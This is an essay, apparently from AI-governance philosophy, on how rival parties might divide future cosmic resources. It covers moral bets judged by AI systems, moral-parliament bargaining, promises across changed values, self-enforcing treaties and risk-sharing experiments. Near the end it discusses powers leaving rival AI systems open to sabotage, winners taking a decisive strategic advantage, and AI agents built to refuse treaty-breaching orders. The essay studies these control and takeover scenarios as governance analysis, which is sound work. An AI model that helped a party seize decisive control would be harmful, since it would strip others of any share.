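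The picture of the walk doesn't show that reflection diverges, because it assumes that people's directions are at least partly random. Walkers who all head downhill can start far apart and end up in the same valley. The question is whether anything about morality pulls people toward the same values in this way.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If so, people with better arguments and fewer factual errors may well come to share the same moral beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this convergence is more likely if realism is true, but they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange or even alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, many may prefer not to find out what is right, much as people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. If they don't, everyone might agree on the correct view but few might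 act on it.

Subjectivists think that what is good, for each person, depends on that person's own preferences, or on those an idealised version of them would have. This narrows the gap between what morality requires and what people want, but it also removes the main reason to expect agreement. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare relying on shared human preferences to settle these questions to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

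People can also reflect in different ways. One person might trust strong intuitions while another prefers simple principles, and they might disagree about how far to move from their starting views. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that an idealised self can supply an authoritative standard, partly because what that self would value may be indeterminate. If so, even one person's reflection might have no single correct result.

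If subjectivism is true, "give everything to the correct view" means something different to each party. A guaranteed share can't insure against something all parties would count as an error, and each party needs its own resources to pursue whatever it comes to value.

If realism is true, dividing the future improves the chance that somebody with resources finds the right view. Suppose each of two parties has an independent 30 percent chance of finding and acting on it. If one party wins everything, the chance of success is 30 percent. If both keep a share, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. The average share of resources held by a party that succeeds is 30 percent either way. Division therefore helps most if a modest share is enough to achieve most of what is valuable on the correct view, or if the party that finds that view can trade with the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse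 put more hope in such partial convergence followed by trade than in everyone reaching the same view, and they warn that concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone powerful holds the right one.

Someone who expects no convergence might seek as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this would achieve very little. A person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would add about a ten-millionth of the value of total control. They think the same person could do more good by improving everyone's prospects, in case reflection does lead people to converge. The argument is much weaker for a government with an even chance of controlling everything.

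### A bet on a moral question

People who expect reflection to settle a moral question can bet on the answer. The earlier trade between Ava and Ben, from Forethought's 2026 paper, is such a bet. In the high-stakes case, which both consider 10 percent likely, totalism is correct, meaning that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Ben, who has no strong moral view, gives up his 50 units in that case for 6 of Ava's in the other. He would break even at 50 × 0.1/0.9, or about 5.6 units. Ava's expected value rises from 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545 to 0.1 × 100 × 100 + 0.9 × 44 = 1,039.6.

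Ava could gain more in a large market with many people like Ben, where the probability sets the limit on her gain. At fair odds, one unit in the 90 percent case trades for nine units in the 10 percent case. If Ava sells all 50 of her ordinary units, she gets 450 more high-stakes units, for a total of 500. Her expected value is then 0.1 × 100 × 500 = 5,000, about 9.2 times what she started with.

If *q* is the probability of high stakes and *m* is the multiplier, she can increase her expected value by a factor of

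m / (qm + 1 − q).

This never exceeds 1/q, which is 10 here, however large *m* becomes. A larger multiplier raises the value of the units she buys, but it equally raises the value of the 50 high-stakes units she already had. She can only move resources from the likely case to the unlikely one, which at fair odds multiplies her high-stakes holdings by at most 1/q.

A bet like this gives Ava more if she is right and less if she is wrong, whereas a guaranteed share does the opposite for someone who loses power. Forethought argues that such bets tend to shift resources towards people who act on the true moral view, whatever it is. But if totalism is false, the resources go to Ben, who doesn't plan to act on the true view either.

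Two committed rivals could do better. Suppose the welfarists and the ecologists each have half of the future and agree that each side is equally likely to be right. If each promises to give its half to the other if the other is right, the correct view gets everything instead of half. That doubling is the most the formula allows when *q* is one half. Rivals who want only their present aims and have diminishing returns would refuse the deal.

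### An AI system as judge

Ava and Ben need somebody to decide who has won, because moral questions rarely get answers as clear as a mathematical proof. Forethought suggests that they use an AI system, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree in advance on the wording of the question, the date, and tests of the system's fairness, openness and rigour. The system would review the state of the debate, do its own reasoning, and then rule for Ava, rule for Ben or cancel the bet.

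An AI judge would have no personal ties to either side. Its biases might be easier to audit than a human's, and it could build a track record on many similar questions. Forethought also expects an intelligence explosion to speed up philosophy, so bets might be settled within a few years.

Even a good judge would make mistakes, and these matter most when the outcome is unlikely. Suppose the judge is right 90 percent of the time, whether totalism is true or false. In 100 such bets, totalism would be true in 10, and the judge would confirm it in 9 of them. It would be false in the other 90, and the judge would wrongly confirm it in 9 of those. Half the rulings in Ava's favour would therefore be mistaken. Ben would have to pay out in 18 percent of cases, so the least he would accept rises from 5.6 units to about 11. In a large market, the most Ava could gain falls from 9.2 times her starting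 value to about 4.6 times.

Choosing the judge may be harder than tolerating its errors. If systems with different training give different verdicts, the choice of system decides the bet. Each side could privately ask every candidate and agree only to those that favoured it. Naming a future system would prevent this, but whoever trains that system could then influence the result. Ava and Ben might accept that risk from a company with no interest in their bet. The US and China would find it much harder to accept, since the likely developers are American and Chinese. And if subjectivism is true, there is no independent fact for the judge to discover, so its verdict may reflect its training more than ethics.

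Forethought also worries that people will make bets they later recognise as foolish, not just unlucky. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests letting a later AI system cancel bets that were unwise from the start, or capping stakes at, say, 10 percent of a person's eventual claim on future resources, which would also limit the damage a bad judge can do.

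### Bargaining inside one mind

A person who is unsure which moral view is right faces a version of the parties' problem. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

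In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40 percent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 percent that all animals matter, including clams, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed her most likely theory, she would eat the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly opposes.

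The delegates compromise because they expect a lottery in which each dish's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the result, so the others have a reason to bargain with it.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market in which each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources. Suppose Jane is torn equally between the view that it is good to create more happy people and the view that it is wrong to create anyone. If one representative spent half of Jane's savings on fertility treatment and the other spent half on contraception, their efforts would cancel out. In the paper's numbers, each representative values spending everything on its own cause at 10, on the other's at −10, and on bed nets against malaria at 3. Splitting the money between their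 two causes is worth 0 to each, so they agree to spend it all on bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare this to Ord's moral trade between people.

If this is the right way to handle moral uncertainty, a person torn between the welfarists and the ecologists has a reason to want a divided future, whichever side is likely to win. The main rival approach, maximising expected moral value, usually leads to choosing one side. Suppose Jane is 60 percent confident in a view on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 percent confident in a view on which the reverse is true. If the two views' scales are comparable, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens 2.6, so all her money should go to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would instead give 60 percent to deworming and 40 percent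 to soup kitchens.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply Nash's bargaining formula in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, but tentatively prefer a version of the expected-value approach. They object, among other things, that when each theory's values are linear, the formula treats splitting a charitable budget as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. Most people who want to split the money would not be happy with the coin. Applied to the future, the formula would treat dividing it as no better than racing for all of it at the same odds.

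### Where the comparison with real parties fails

Seats in a moral parliament depend on how likely each theory is to be right, while shares in a real negotiation depend on how likely each party is to prevail. A view that someone considers 60 percent likely to be correct, but that has a 5 percent chance of gaining power, would hold most of the seats in the parliament and get very little in the negotiation.

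Real parties also know roughly what happens if talks fail, because they would go back to the race. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories within one mind is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what failure would mean. They consider several possibilities, such as the worst result for each theory or a lottery between their favourite options, and which one is chosen can change the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each representative would spend its own share if talks failed.

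Imaginary delegates are also easier to manage than governments. Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide the outcome, but then choose the option with the most votes, because a real lottery might pick something almost everyone opposes. They can stipulate that the delegates never find out and never lie about their preferences. Governments would notice the trick, and they have strong reasons to exaggerate their preferences.

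Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, notes that each delegate is certain of its own theory, which makes it hard to explain why anyone should study ethics. Suppose a philanthropist is 60 percent confident that fighting poverty matters most and 40 percent confident that AI safety does, and further study would bring both to 50 percent. The poverty delegates would oppose the study because it would take seats from them, even though the philanthropist might want to know the answer. Real parties can be more flexible, because they can contain people with doubts who might accept a smaller share for a better chance of finding out whether they are right.

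Plant also considers whether a stronger theory could overpower a weaker one. He thinks it usually wouldn't, because it would benefit from the weaker theory's cooperation in later decisions. But a party that has taken control of everything may never need its rival's cooperation again.

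## Who is owed a share after values change

Assigning shares to parties instead of doctrines lets the parties change their minds, but makes it unclear who counts as "the welfarists". The people who signed the agreement may be dead, their successors may disagree with them, and the AI systems that manage the stars may have come to value something different from either.

### Four possible owners

Suppose the animal welfarists and the deep ecologists agree to split the Milky Way's 100 billion stars equally. Each group has a billion members and an assembly that signed the agreement on their behalf. A century later, 900 million of the welfarists or their heirs have become ecologists and want to leave wild nature alone, including the suffering in it. Who controls the welfarists' 50 billion stars?

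If the share belongs to individuals, each member controls an equal part of it and keeps that part after changing sides. If it belongs to the doctrine as written, the 100 million remaining welfarists or a body of trustees must keep the stars free of wild animal suffering. That duty would remain even if nobody believed in the doctrine any more.

If the share belongs to the institution that signed, the assembly decides, and under majority rule the remaining welfarists lose everything. Finally, the share might belong to whatever the signatories would endorse on reflection. Converts might then get the stars if they were persuaded by arguments the founders would have accepted, but they would not if they were swayed by clever propaganda.

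| Who holds the claim | Stars run as welfarists want | Stars run as ecologists want |
|---|---|---|
| The members | 5 billion | 95 billion |
| The doctrine as written | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| The assembly, by majority vote | None | 100 billion |
| What the signatories would endorse on reflection | Depends on the verdict | Depends on the verdict |

When they sign, the founders could compare these rules as gambles. Suppose they care only about their present aims, have square-root values, and think it equally likely that 90 percent of their own members will convert or that 90 percent of the ecologists will. The doctrine rule guarantees them half the galaxy. Under the membership rule they get either 95 percent or 5 percent, which is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 36 percent. Under majority rule they get everything or nothing, which is worth only a guaranteed 25 percent, the same as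 an even race for the whole galaxy. If a treaty names only the institution, both sides could therefore end up competing for members instead of power, and be no better insured than before.

### The nobleman and his wife

The best-known case of someone trying to bind a later self is in the philosopher Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

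Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat; the troops should retreat. A friend who promised never to give a smoker cigarettes may be right to refuse when the smoker later asks for one, but only because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The middle-aged husband is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she made her promise to somebody else, the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

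Parfit finds it natural for her to think this way. In his view, a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memories and character traits, which can weaken by degrees. He says much the same of nations. A descendant of the Habsburg emperors could fairly call it a trivial truth that modern Austria is still Austria.

The 900 million converts are in the husband's position. If the ecologists made their promise to the founders, the converts may be unable to release the ecologists from it. Declaring the clause permanent would not be enough, just as it was not enough for the general.

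The ecologists, however, are a poor substitute for the wife. She refuses to give in out of loyalty to the young man she married, though giving in would presumably make her life more comfortable. The ecologists have no such loyalty to the founders, and they would gain up to 50 billion stars by giving in. Founders who want to bind their successors should therefore give the veto to someone who shares their aims, such as the remaining welfarists, or to a trustee who gains nothing either way.

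Parfit also noticed that a promise is less secure when its maker changes than when its recipient does. I can clearly promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. It is less clear that I can promise that all my later selves will help you, since perhaps I can commit only my present self. Parfit thinks it plausible that a commitment weakens as the maker's connection to the earlier self weakens. In a division of the galaxy, each party both makes and receives a promise, so a change in a party's values weakens its duty to respect the other side's share more than its right to its own.

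That would give every party a convenient excuse. Parfit replies that someone who robbed a bank this morning fools nobody by saying "it was only my past self who robbed the bank." But the excuse is harder to dismiss after a century, when a government could sincerely say that it shares nothing with the one that signed. *Parfit and the Russians*, a 1989 reply in *Analysis*, argues that the nobleman's case is more complex than Parfit allows and that living by his view might be much harder. With treaties, one difficulty is that a state can't plan around a promise if it has to keep checking whether its partner is still the same party.

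### What converts owe the founders

Even if the converts control the stars, they may owe the founders something. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a kind of corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. Someone whose values change over a lifetime should rank outcomes by a weighted average,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

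where Uᵢ measures how good self *i* finds an outcome and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Another self may get more weight if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present one, if its values are closer, or if it made sacrifices from which the present self benefits.

Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Her values then changed, and she now wants to study particle physics. She has a university place only because of the work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. Pettigrew argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices owe it to whoever made them to give their wishes some weight. The welfarist founders gave up their chance of the whole galaxy to guarantee their successors half of it, so the converts seem to be in Blandine's position.

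The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies, first, that Nozick's own theory lets people create duties for others without their consent, by claiming land and so obliging everyone else to respect the claim. Second, a benefit may create a duty that nobody is entitled to enforce. The second reply is enough for Blandine, but a duty that nobody may enforce would be little comfort to the remaining welfarists.

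Giving the founders weight doesn't guarantee them stars either. Suppose the converts give the founders' values a weight of one quarter and their own three quarters, and both sets of values rate control of the whole galaxy equally highly. The weighted average is highest when 25 billion stars stay free of suffering if the values are logarithmic, 10 billion if they are square-root, and zero if they are linear.

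The two generations can also apply the method and reach opposite conclusions. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He likes the idea now but expects that by then he will want the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because a future self with such different values deserves less weight. By the same reasoning, the founders should commit the stars to their doctrine. But the converts can discount the founders' values for being so far from their own. It might then be right for the founders to make that commitment and for the converts to try to undo it.

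### What the founders would have endorsed

Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* explains why we may not be able to judge between the generations by asking what the founders would have endorsed on reflection. Imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it will think it revealed a better way to live. Asking what the altruist would think with more information doesn't help, because the dispute is about whether reading the novel counts as becoming informed or being damaged.

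The order in which people read books and have experiences might also change what they end up valuing. Choosing the right way to reflect seems to require the right kind of reflection, much as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by using the best voting rule. A version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy might want things that the present Carlsmith could never understand. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide which of their possible ideal selves to listen to, and so partly create their values rather than simply discover them.

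For the welfarists, this means that "on reflection" has no settled meaning until the treaty defines it. The parties would have to specify who reflects, for how long, with what information and under whose supervision, and each would bargain for the method most likely to favour it. The idea may still be useful in extreme cases. Carlsmith allows that someone's possible ideal selves might disagree about much but nearly all reject some aims, such as eating as many bricks as possible. Similarly, almost any reasonable method would exclude a conversion caused by drugs or threats.

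### Frozen values and poached members

Each rule would also affect how the parties behave during the century. If the share belongs to the members, the ecologists gain 50 stars for every welfarist they convert, which gives them a strong reason to send missionaries. Under majority rule, they gain nothing from the first 500 million converts but 50 billion stars from the next one.

The welfarists could protect themselves by freezing their values. They might censor outside arguments, expel doubters before they can vote, or hand the stars to AI systems trained never to change their aims. Tying the share to a doctrine removes the reward for missionary work, but it creates a different reason to freeze. If the welfarists later decided that their founders had been wrong about which animals suffer, revising the doctrine would put their claim at risk, and the ecologists would have a strong reason to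 report the change.

Banning all persuasion would prevent open debate, which can benefit both sides. Tomasik points out that many people are glad to have their minds changed by evidence and good arguments. They object to deceptive images, smears and other underhanded methods, and groups that rely on these could both gain by agreeing to stop. But people disagree about which methods are underhanded. Tomasik imagines a farmer who believes in slavery and regards even a purely intellectual attempt to change his mind as an attack. His opponents might have to give him something, perhaps a couple of shirts, to get him to listen. A treaty could likewise let the ecologists give the welfarists something in return for the right to preach to them.

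The parties could also tie part of each share to a doctrine and let the rest move with members who convert. Suppose each side reserves 20 of its 50 billion stars for its founding aims. If 90 percent of the welfarists convert, the remaining members keep 3 billion stars, and the reserve brings the welfarist total to 23 billion. If 90 percent of the ecologists convert instead, the welfarists end up with 77 billion. Founders who value a share by its square root would consider an even chance of these two results as good as a guaranteed 46 percent of the galaxy, compared with 36 percent without the reserve. Missionaries would still gain stars for their side, but only 30 per convert.

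Values may also change without any missionaries. Tomasik doubts that a division made before colonisation could work forever, because agents that learn and change rapidly would have to keep the same goals for billions of years. He thinks this would be very hard to achieve in advanced AI systems. Beliefs and values would probably diverge between galaxies that were out of contact, which could eventually lead to conflict.

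Distance is a problem even within one galaxy, because in a century news of the welfarists' conversion could cross only a thousandth of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide. Settlers who left in the first year might still hold the founders' values, or might have drifted towards something neither side had thought of. Tomasik's doubt most damages the doctrine rule, which relies on somebody continuing to apply the doctrine faithfully. The members could keep owning their stars whatever they came to value, but their ownership wouldn't guarantee the founders anything.

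A shorter agreement would require less of everyone. Forethought suggests that parties unsure how their values will evolve could divide only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, for example, and promise to negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them. But Forethought sees two serious problems with this approach. If one side has become much stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the agreement will provide much less insurance. And if both sides expect the review, they may race to become the stronger one before it happens.

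### Regret and the right to cancel

The difference Forethought draws between foolish bets and unlucky ones also applies to agreements to divide the future. A power that would have won the race may wish it had never signed, but that is bad luck and no reason to cancel the deal. A deal is foolish if a party reasoned badly, given what it could have known at the time. For example, someone might sign away a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later realise how much they could have done with those resources.

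The converts' regret comes from a change in values. They didn't lose a gamble, and the founders may have reasoned well from the values they held. Pettigrew's example of Cheragh shows why such regret isn't proof of a mistake. If she writes the novel she has been planning, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so she can't use regret to judge which is better. A division could likewise lead the welfarists to regret it, if living peacefully beside the ecologists for a century was what changed their minds.

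Courts already release people from contracts for duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests that society could cancel early deals for poor reasoning too, though not for bad luck. It hopes that rapid growth in understanding during an intelligence explosion, along with AI help for judges, would make this workable. It leaves open who would decide, by what standard, and how they would tell a real mistake from ordinary regret.

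This safeguard is reasonable for individuals, whom Forethought mainly has in mind here, because a court can cancel their deal and return what each staked. But once a great power has prevailed, cancelling the deal gives the winner everything, so the loser would never ask for that.

The winner might also have a plausible case. Suppose the US and China have square-root values, put their odds of winning at 50 percent each and agree to equal shares, and the US then wins. An equal split was acceptable to the US only if its chance of winning was below about 70 percent. Its lawyers need only argue that a competent analyst would have put the chance higher than that, which many people would find easy to believe after an American victory.

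Even a small risk of wrongful cancellation would reduce the deal's value. Suppose two powers with even odds of winning agree to divide 10,000 units equally, but there is a 10 percent chance that a judge will wrongly cancel the deal after the winner is known. The deal is then worth about 4,720 guaranteed units to a power with square-root values and about 3,380 to one with logarithmic values. Without that risk, it would be worth 5,000 to either. The party that most fears losing had the strongest reason to sign, and the risk of wrongful cancellation also reduces the deal's value most for that party.

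Changed values can provide a similar excuse. Forethought accepts that people may make early deals because of moral mistakes they later recognise, so the converts could argue that the founders reasoned badly about wild nature. The ecologists would agree, so both assemblies would favour cancelling the deal. Only the 100 million remaining welfarists would object.

The parties could make the exit harder to abuse by hearing complaints only while the race is still open, when neither side knows whether it would gain from cancelling. They could restrict the judge to evidence available at the time of signing. They could also agree that a successful complaint would correct the terms and never cancel the deal. If the judge decided that the US's chance had been 80 percent, the US might receive 8,000 units instead of 5,000. It would still gain 3,000 units by winning the argument, but China would keep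 2,000.

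## What could make a winner pay

A judge might rule after the race that the US owes China 2,000 of the 10,000 units, but if the US has won, nobody can make it hand them over. A winner might still feel bound by morality, or by a theory of rational choice under which it should keep a promise that was wise to make. This section sets those reasons aside for now and assumes that each party cares only about the resources it will control.

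Say the US has won permanently, controls a total of *R*, and has promised China an amount *s*. Paying leaves it with a value of u(R − s), and refusing leaves it with u(R). More is always better for it, so

u(R) > u(R − s) for every *s* above zero.

China has no army, trade or votes left to respond with, so the US does best by paying nothing, however small the promised share. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep at every moment without outside force. After a single, permanent victory, the only self-enforcing division gives the winner everything. Spreading the payments over a million years doesn't help, because the winner does better by refusing each one.

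Diminishing returns gave both powers a reason to sign, but they don't give the winner a reason to pay. They reduce the winner's loss from paying, but the winner still gets nothing in return. A winner with square-root values loses about 29 percent of the value of total control by handing over half of everything, and half a percent by handing over 1 percent. With the logarithmic values of the two-power example, a winner who hands over half loses less than 8 percent.

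A state that breaks a treaty today risks sanctions and a bad reputation. Forethought points out that these threats don't matter if breaking the treaty lets a state dominate everyone who might carry them out.

### When power can change hands

Parties that win elections often leave their opponents more than they have to, partly because they expect to lose a later election. A simple model shows how strong this incentive is.

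In each period, the party in power divides one unit of resources between itself and one other party. Power then has a chance *q* of passing to the other side each period. Each party values resources at their square root and gives the next period *d* times as much weight as the present one. They have agreed on equal shares, and both expect that after any breach, whoever holds power will take everything from then on.

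Keeping the agreement gives each party √0.5, or about 0.707, in every period, which adds up to 0.707/(1 − d). Let *V* be the value of holding power after a breach, and *W* the value of being out of power. Then

V = 1 + d[(1 − q)V + qW]

W = d[qV + (1 − q)W].

Solving these gives V = ½ × [1/(1 − d) + 1/(1 − d + 2dq)]. The party in power keeps the agreement if 0.707/(1 − d) is at least as large as *V*, which simplifies to

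q ≥ 0.71 × (1 − d)/d.

If *d* is 0.95, the chance of losing power has to be at least about 3.7 percent per period, or one change of power every 27 periods on average. If *d* is 0.99, about 0.7 percent is enough. Patience helps because the party in power gains immediately from breaking the agreement and loses only later.

The number 0.71 is 0.293 divided by 0.414. The party in power gives up 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 by sharing this period. Sharing is worth 0.707 + 0.707 − 1 = 0.414 more to the two parties together than letting one of them take everything. The same calculation works for other values and other agreements.

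| Agreement | Values | Chance of losing power needed when *d* is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Logarithmic, as in the two-power example | 0.5 percent |
| 90 percent to the party in power, 10 percent to the other | Square-root | 1.0 percent |
| Equal shares | Square-root | 3.7 percent |
| Equal shares, but the party out of power keeps 10 percent even after a breach | Square-root | 8.5 percent |
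| One side takes the stars, the other the planets | Linear | 2.6 percent |
| Equal shares of a single resource | Linear | No chance is high enough |

Two linear parties that want the same thing can't sustain any sharing this way. On average, they value taking turns owning everything as much as always owning half, and the party in power gets the first turn. Tomasik's simulators and paperclip makers can sustain sharing because each would lose a useful trading partner if they stopped.

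The model simplifies one by Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, where a party's strength can vary by degrees. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took office. Research on insurance between neighbours suggests why the past matters. Villagers without access to insurance companies often help one another after a bad harvest, but a household with a good harvest may be tempted not to share it. Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, explain that the best self-enforcing arrangement gives a tempted household just enough to keep it from leaving, then holds everyone's consumption steady until another household is tempted. Similarly, a party that was once very strong would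 keep a large share for a while after weakening.

*The dynamics of political compromise* also found that supermajority rules meant to restrain the party in power can lead to less compromise. The fourth row of the table shows a similar effect. Guaranteeing the party out of power a tenth of everything protects it but also makes a breakdown less frightening, so equal shares become harder to sustain. *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) used a related model and found that frequent changes of power make a wider range of efficient compromises sustainable, contrary to the common idea that a stable ruling group would govern with fewer distortions.

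This makes a deal about a decisive strategic advantage harder to sustain, because a party that prevails has very little chance of losing power. The relevant chance is the one the party in power would face after breaking the agreement, since equal shares are worth the same to it whether or not it stays in office. A government with a 10 percent chance of losing power each period, nearly three times what the equal split requires, would still do better to break the agreement if it could use the resources it seized to cut that chance to 1 percent.

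The prospect of a final victory weakens cooperation even before anyone wins. If the model includes a 10 percent chance, each period, that whoever holds power will keep it forever and stop sharing, both parties care less about later punishment because it may never come. Equal sharing then requires about a 12 percent chance of losing power in each period when the contest is still open, up from 3.7 percent.

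A party in decline may attack before it loses the ability to punish the other side. Powell (2004) cites earlier work showing that war can result when military power shifts quickly and states can't commit to an agreement. If China expected to lose the ability to punish the US within two years, and didn't trust the US to keep its promises after that, it might attack while it still could.

### Sharing among people who could leave

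Real people share more than the one-shot calculation predicts and less than the repeated model allows. *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr 2003) reports one of the first experiments of this kind, with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. On the first day, each person chose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing. A day of casual labour paid about 200. On the second day they chose again, but in most villages they could first form groups that would split all their winnings equally.

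The villages had different rules about leaving. In eight of them, members had to share. In six, members who had seen the result of their own gamble could leave secretly and keep what they had won. In another six, they could leave only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting. When sharing was compulsory, 31 percent of people stayed out of the groups. When people could leave secretly, 59 percent stayed out, and when they could leave only publicly, about two thirds did. Group members took bigger risks than people playing alone, but only when nobody could leave.

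Among people who joined a group and then won the higher payoff, 7 of 32 left when they could do so secretly, and 1 of 34 left when they had to do so publicly. About four fifths of the winners who could leave secretly therefore paid, even though nobody could have identified them as defectors. That is more encouraging than the one-shot result, but their neighbours had been willing to join groups with them, and the sums were no more than two days' wages. Fewer winners defected when leaving was public, but fewer people had joined under that rule.

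Barr suggested that villagers might avoid agreements that could shame them or draw them into conflict. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008), a later article on the experiment, offers another possible explanation, that punishing others also harms the punisher. In *Who Shares Risk with Whom under Different Enforcement Mechanisms?* (2011), Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps found that members of the same economic organisation, such as a local savings or farming association, often formed groups when leaving was impossible or secret, but tended not to when it was public. This fits the second explanation, because punishing a fellow member would have damaged an organisation they both needed. Two great powers that depended heavily on each other's trade might also hesitate to punish small breaches.

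Charness and Genicot came closer to testing the repeated model. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, they matched people in anonymous pairs. Each round, one randomly chosen member of the pair received 200 extra units, worth nearly $12. Each person could then give the other any amount, but they couldn't talk or make binding agreements. After each round, the pair had an 80 percent chance of staying together in some sessions and a 90 percent chance in others. The experimenters paid each person for only one round, chosen at random at the end, so that a good round couldn't make up for a bad one.

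In pairs with equal fixed incomes, complete sharing would have meant that the lucky member gave away 100 of the extra units. That member gave 28 on average when the chance of another round was 80 percent, and 55 when it was 90 percent. For someone with square-root values who counted only the income from the experiment, equal sharing becomes self-enforcing once that chance reaches about 84 percent. Players gave more when another round was more likely, as the theory predicts, but even at 90 percent they gave only about half as much as the theory allows. At 80 percent, gifts also shrank as a match went on.

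More cautious people gave more, which supports the idea that they gave as insurance and not just out of kindness. But unequal fixed incomes reduced sharing, which the theory predicted they would increase. The US and China would probably also start from unequal positions.

People can also cheat by hiding what they have. In *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, Ligon and Schechter ran giving games in rural Paraguay. The results matched a model in which people make investments that others can't see in most villages, and models in which people can walk away in some others. No single model explained all the results. Hidden investment would be a far more serious problem between two countries building advanced AI.

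### Growing in step

Forethought first suggests enforcing a division between great powers by preventing either from winning. The two sides would agree to grow at rates that roughly preserve their starting balance, and each would respond to any small breach by the other. They would never reach the one-shot situation, because each could always hurt the other in the next period.

According to Forethought, this works only if both sides can observe each other's resources and capabilities, if no single breach can be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. The US and the Soviet Union relied on similar conditions in their nuclear arms agreements, which they verified with satellites and, later, on-site inspections. They also agreed to limit missile defences, because a country safe from retaliation would have had more reason to attack. Great powers today could deliberately leave their AI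 systems open to sabotage by the other side, so that a country would need a much larger lead before it could safely break the agreement. Forethought cites a proposal of this kind called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Very fast growth makes the inspections harder. Suppose two sides of equal size agree to double once a year, and one secretly doubles every six months. If the other side takes a year to notice, the cheater will be twice its size. If the agreed pace is instead a doubling every two months and the cheater doubles every month, the same delay leaves the cheater 64 times as large as the other side. Inspections quick enough for the first case would detect the cheating in the second only long after the contest was decided.

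Inspectors who counted data centres would also miss better training methods, which can multiply what the same chips achieve. Forethought itself worries that a country could quite easily acquire the decisive technology in secret. The balance also has to cover everyone who might catch up, because otherwise two powers that restrained each other would let a third decide the future.

### AI systems that refuse to cheat

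A government could build its AI army to disobey certain orders. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their owner's instructions except when doing so would breach a designated treaty. If every American system capable of seizing China's galaxies were built this way, a president would have no means of seizing them.

The proposal builds on the idea of law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe as a plausibly desirable kind of AI technology. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, applies the idea to agreements made before AGI, including agreements on colonising space. States and companies act only through agents, so others may be unwilling to sign an agreement with a party that can't show its agents will comply.

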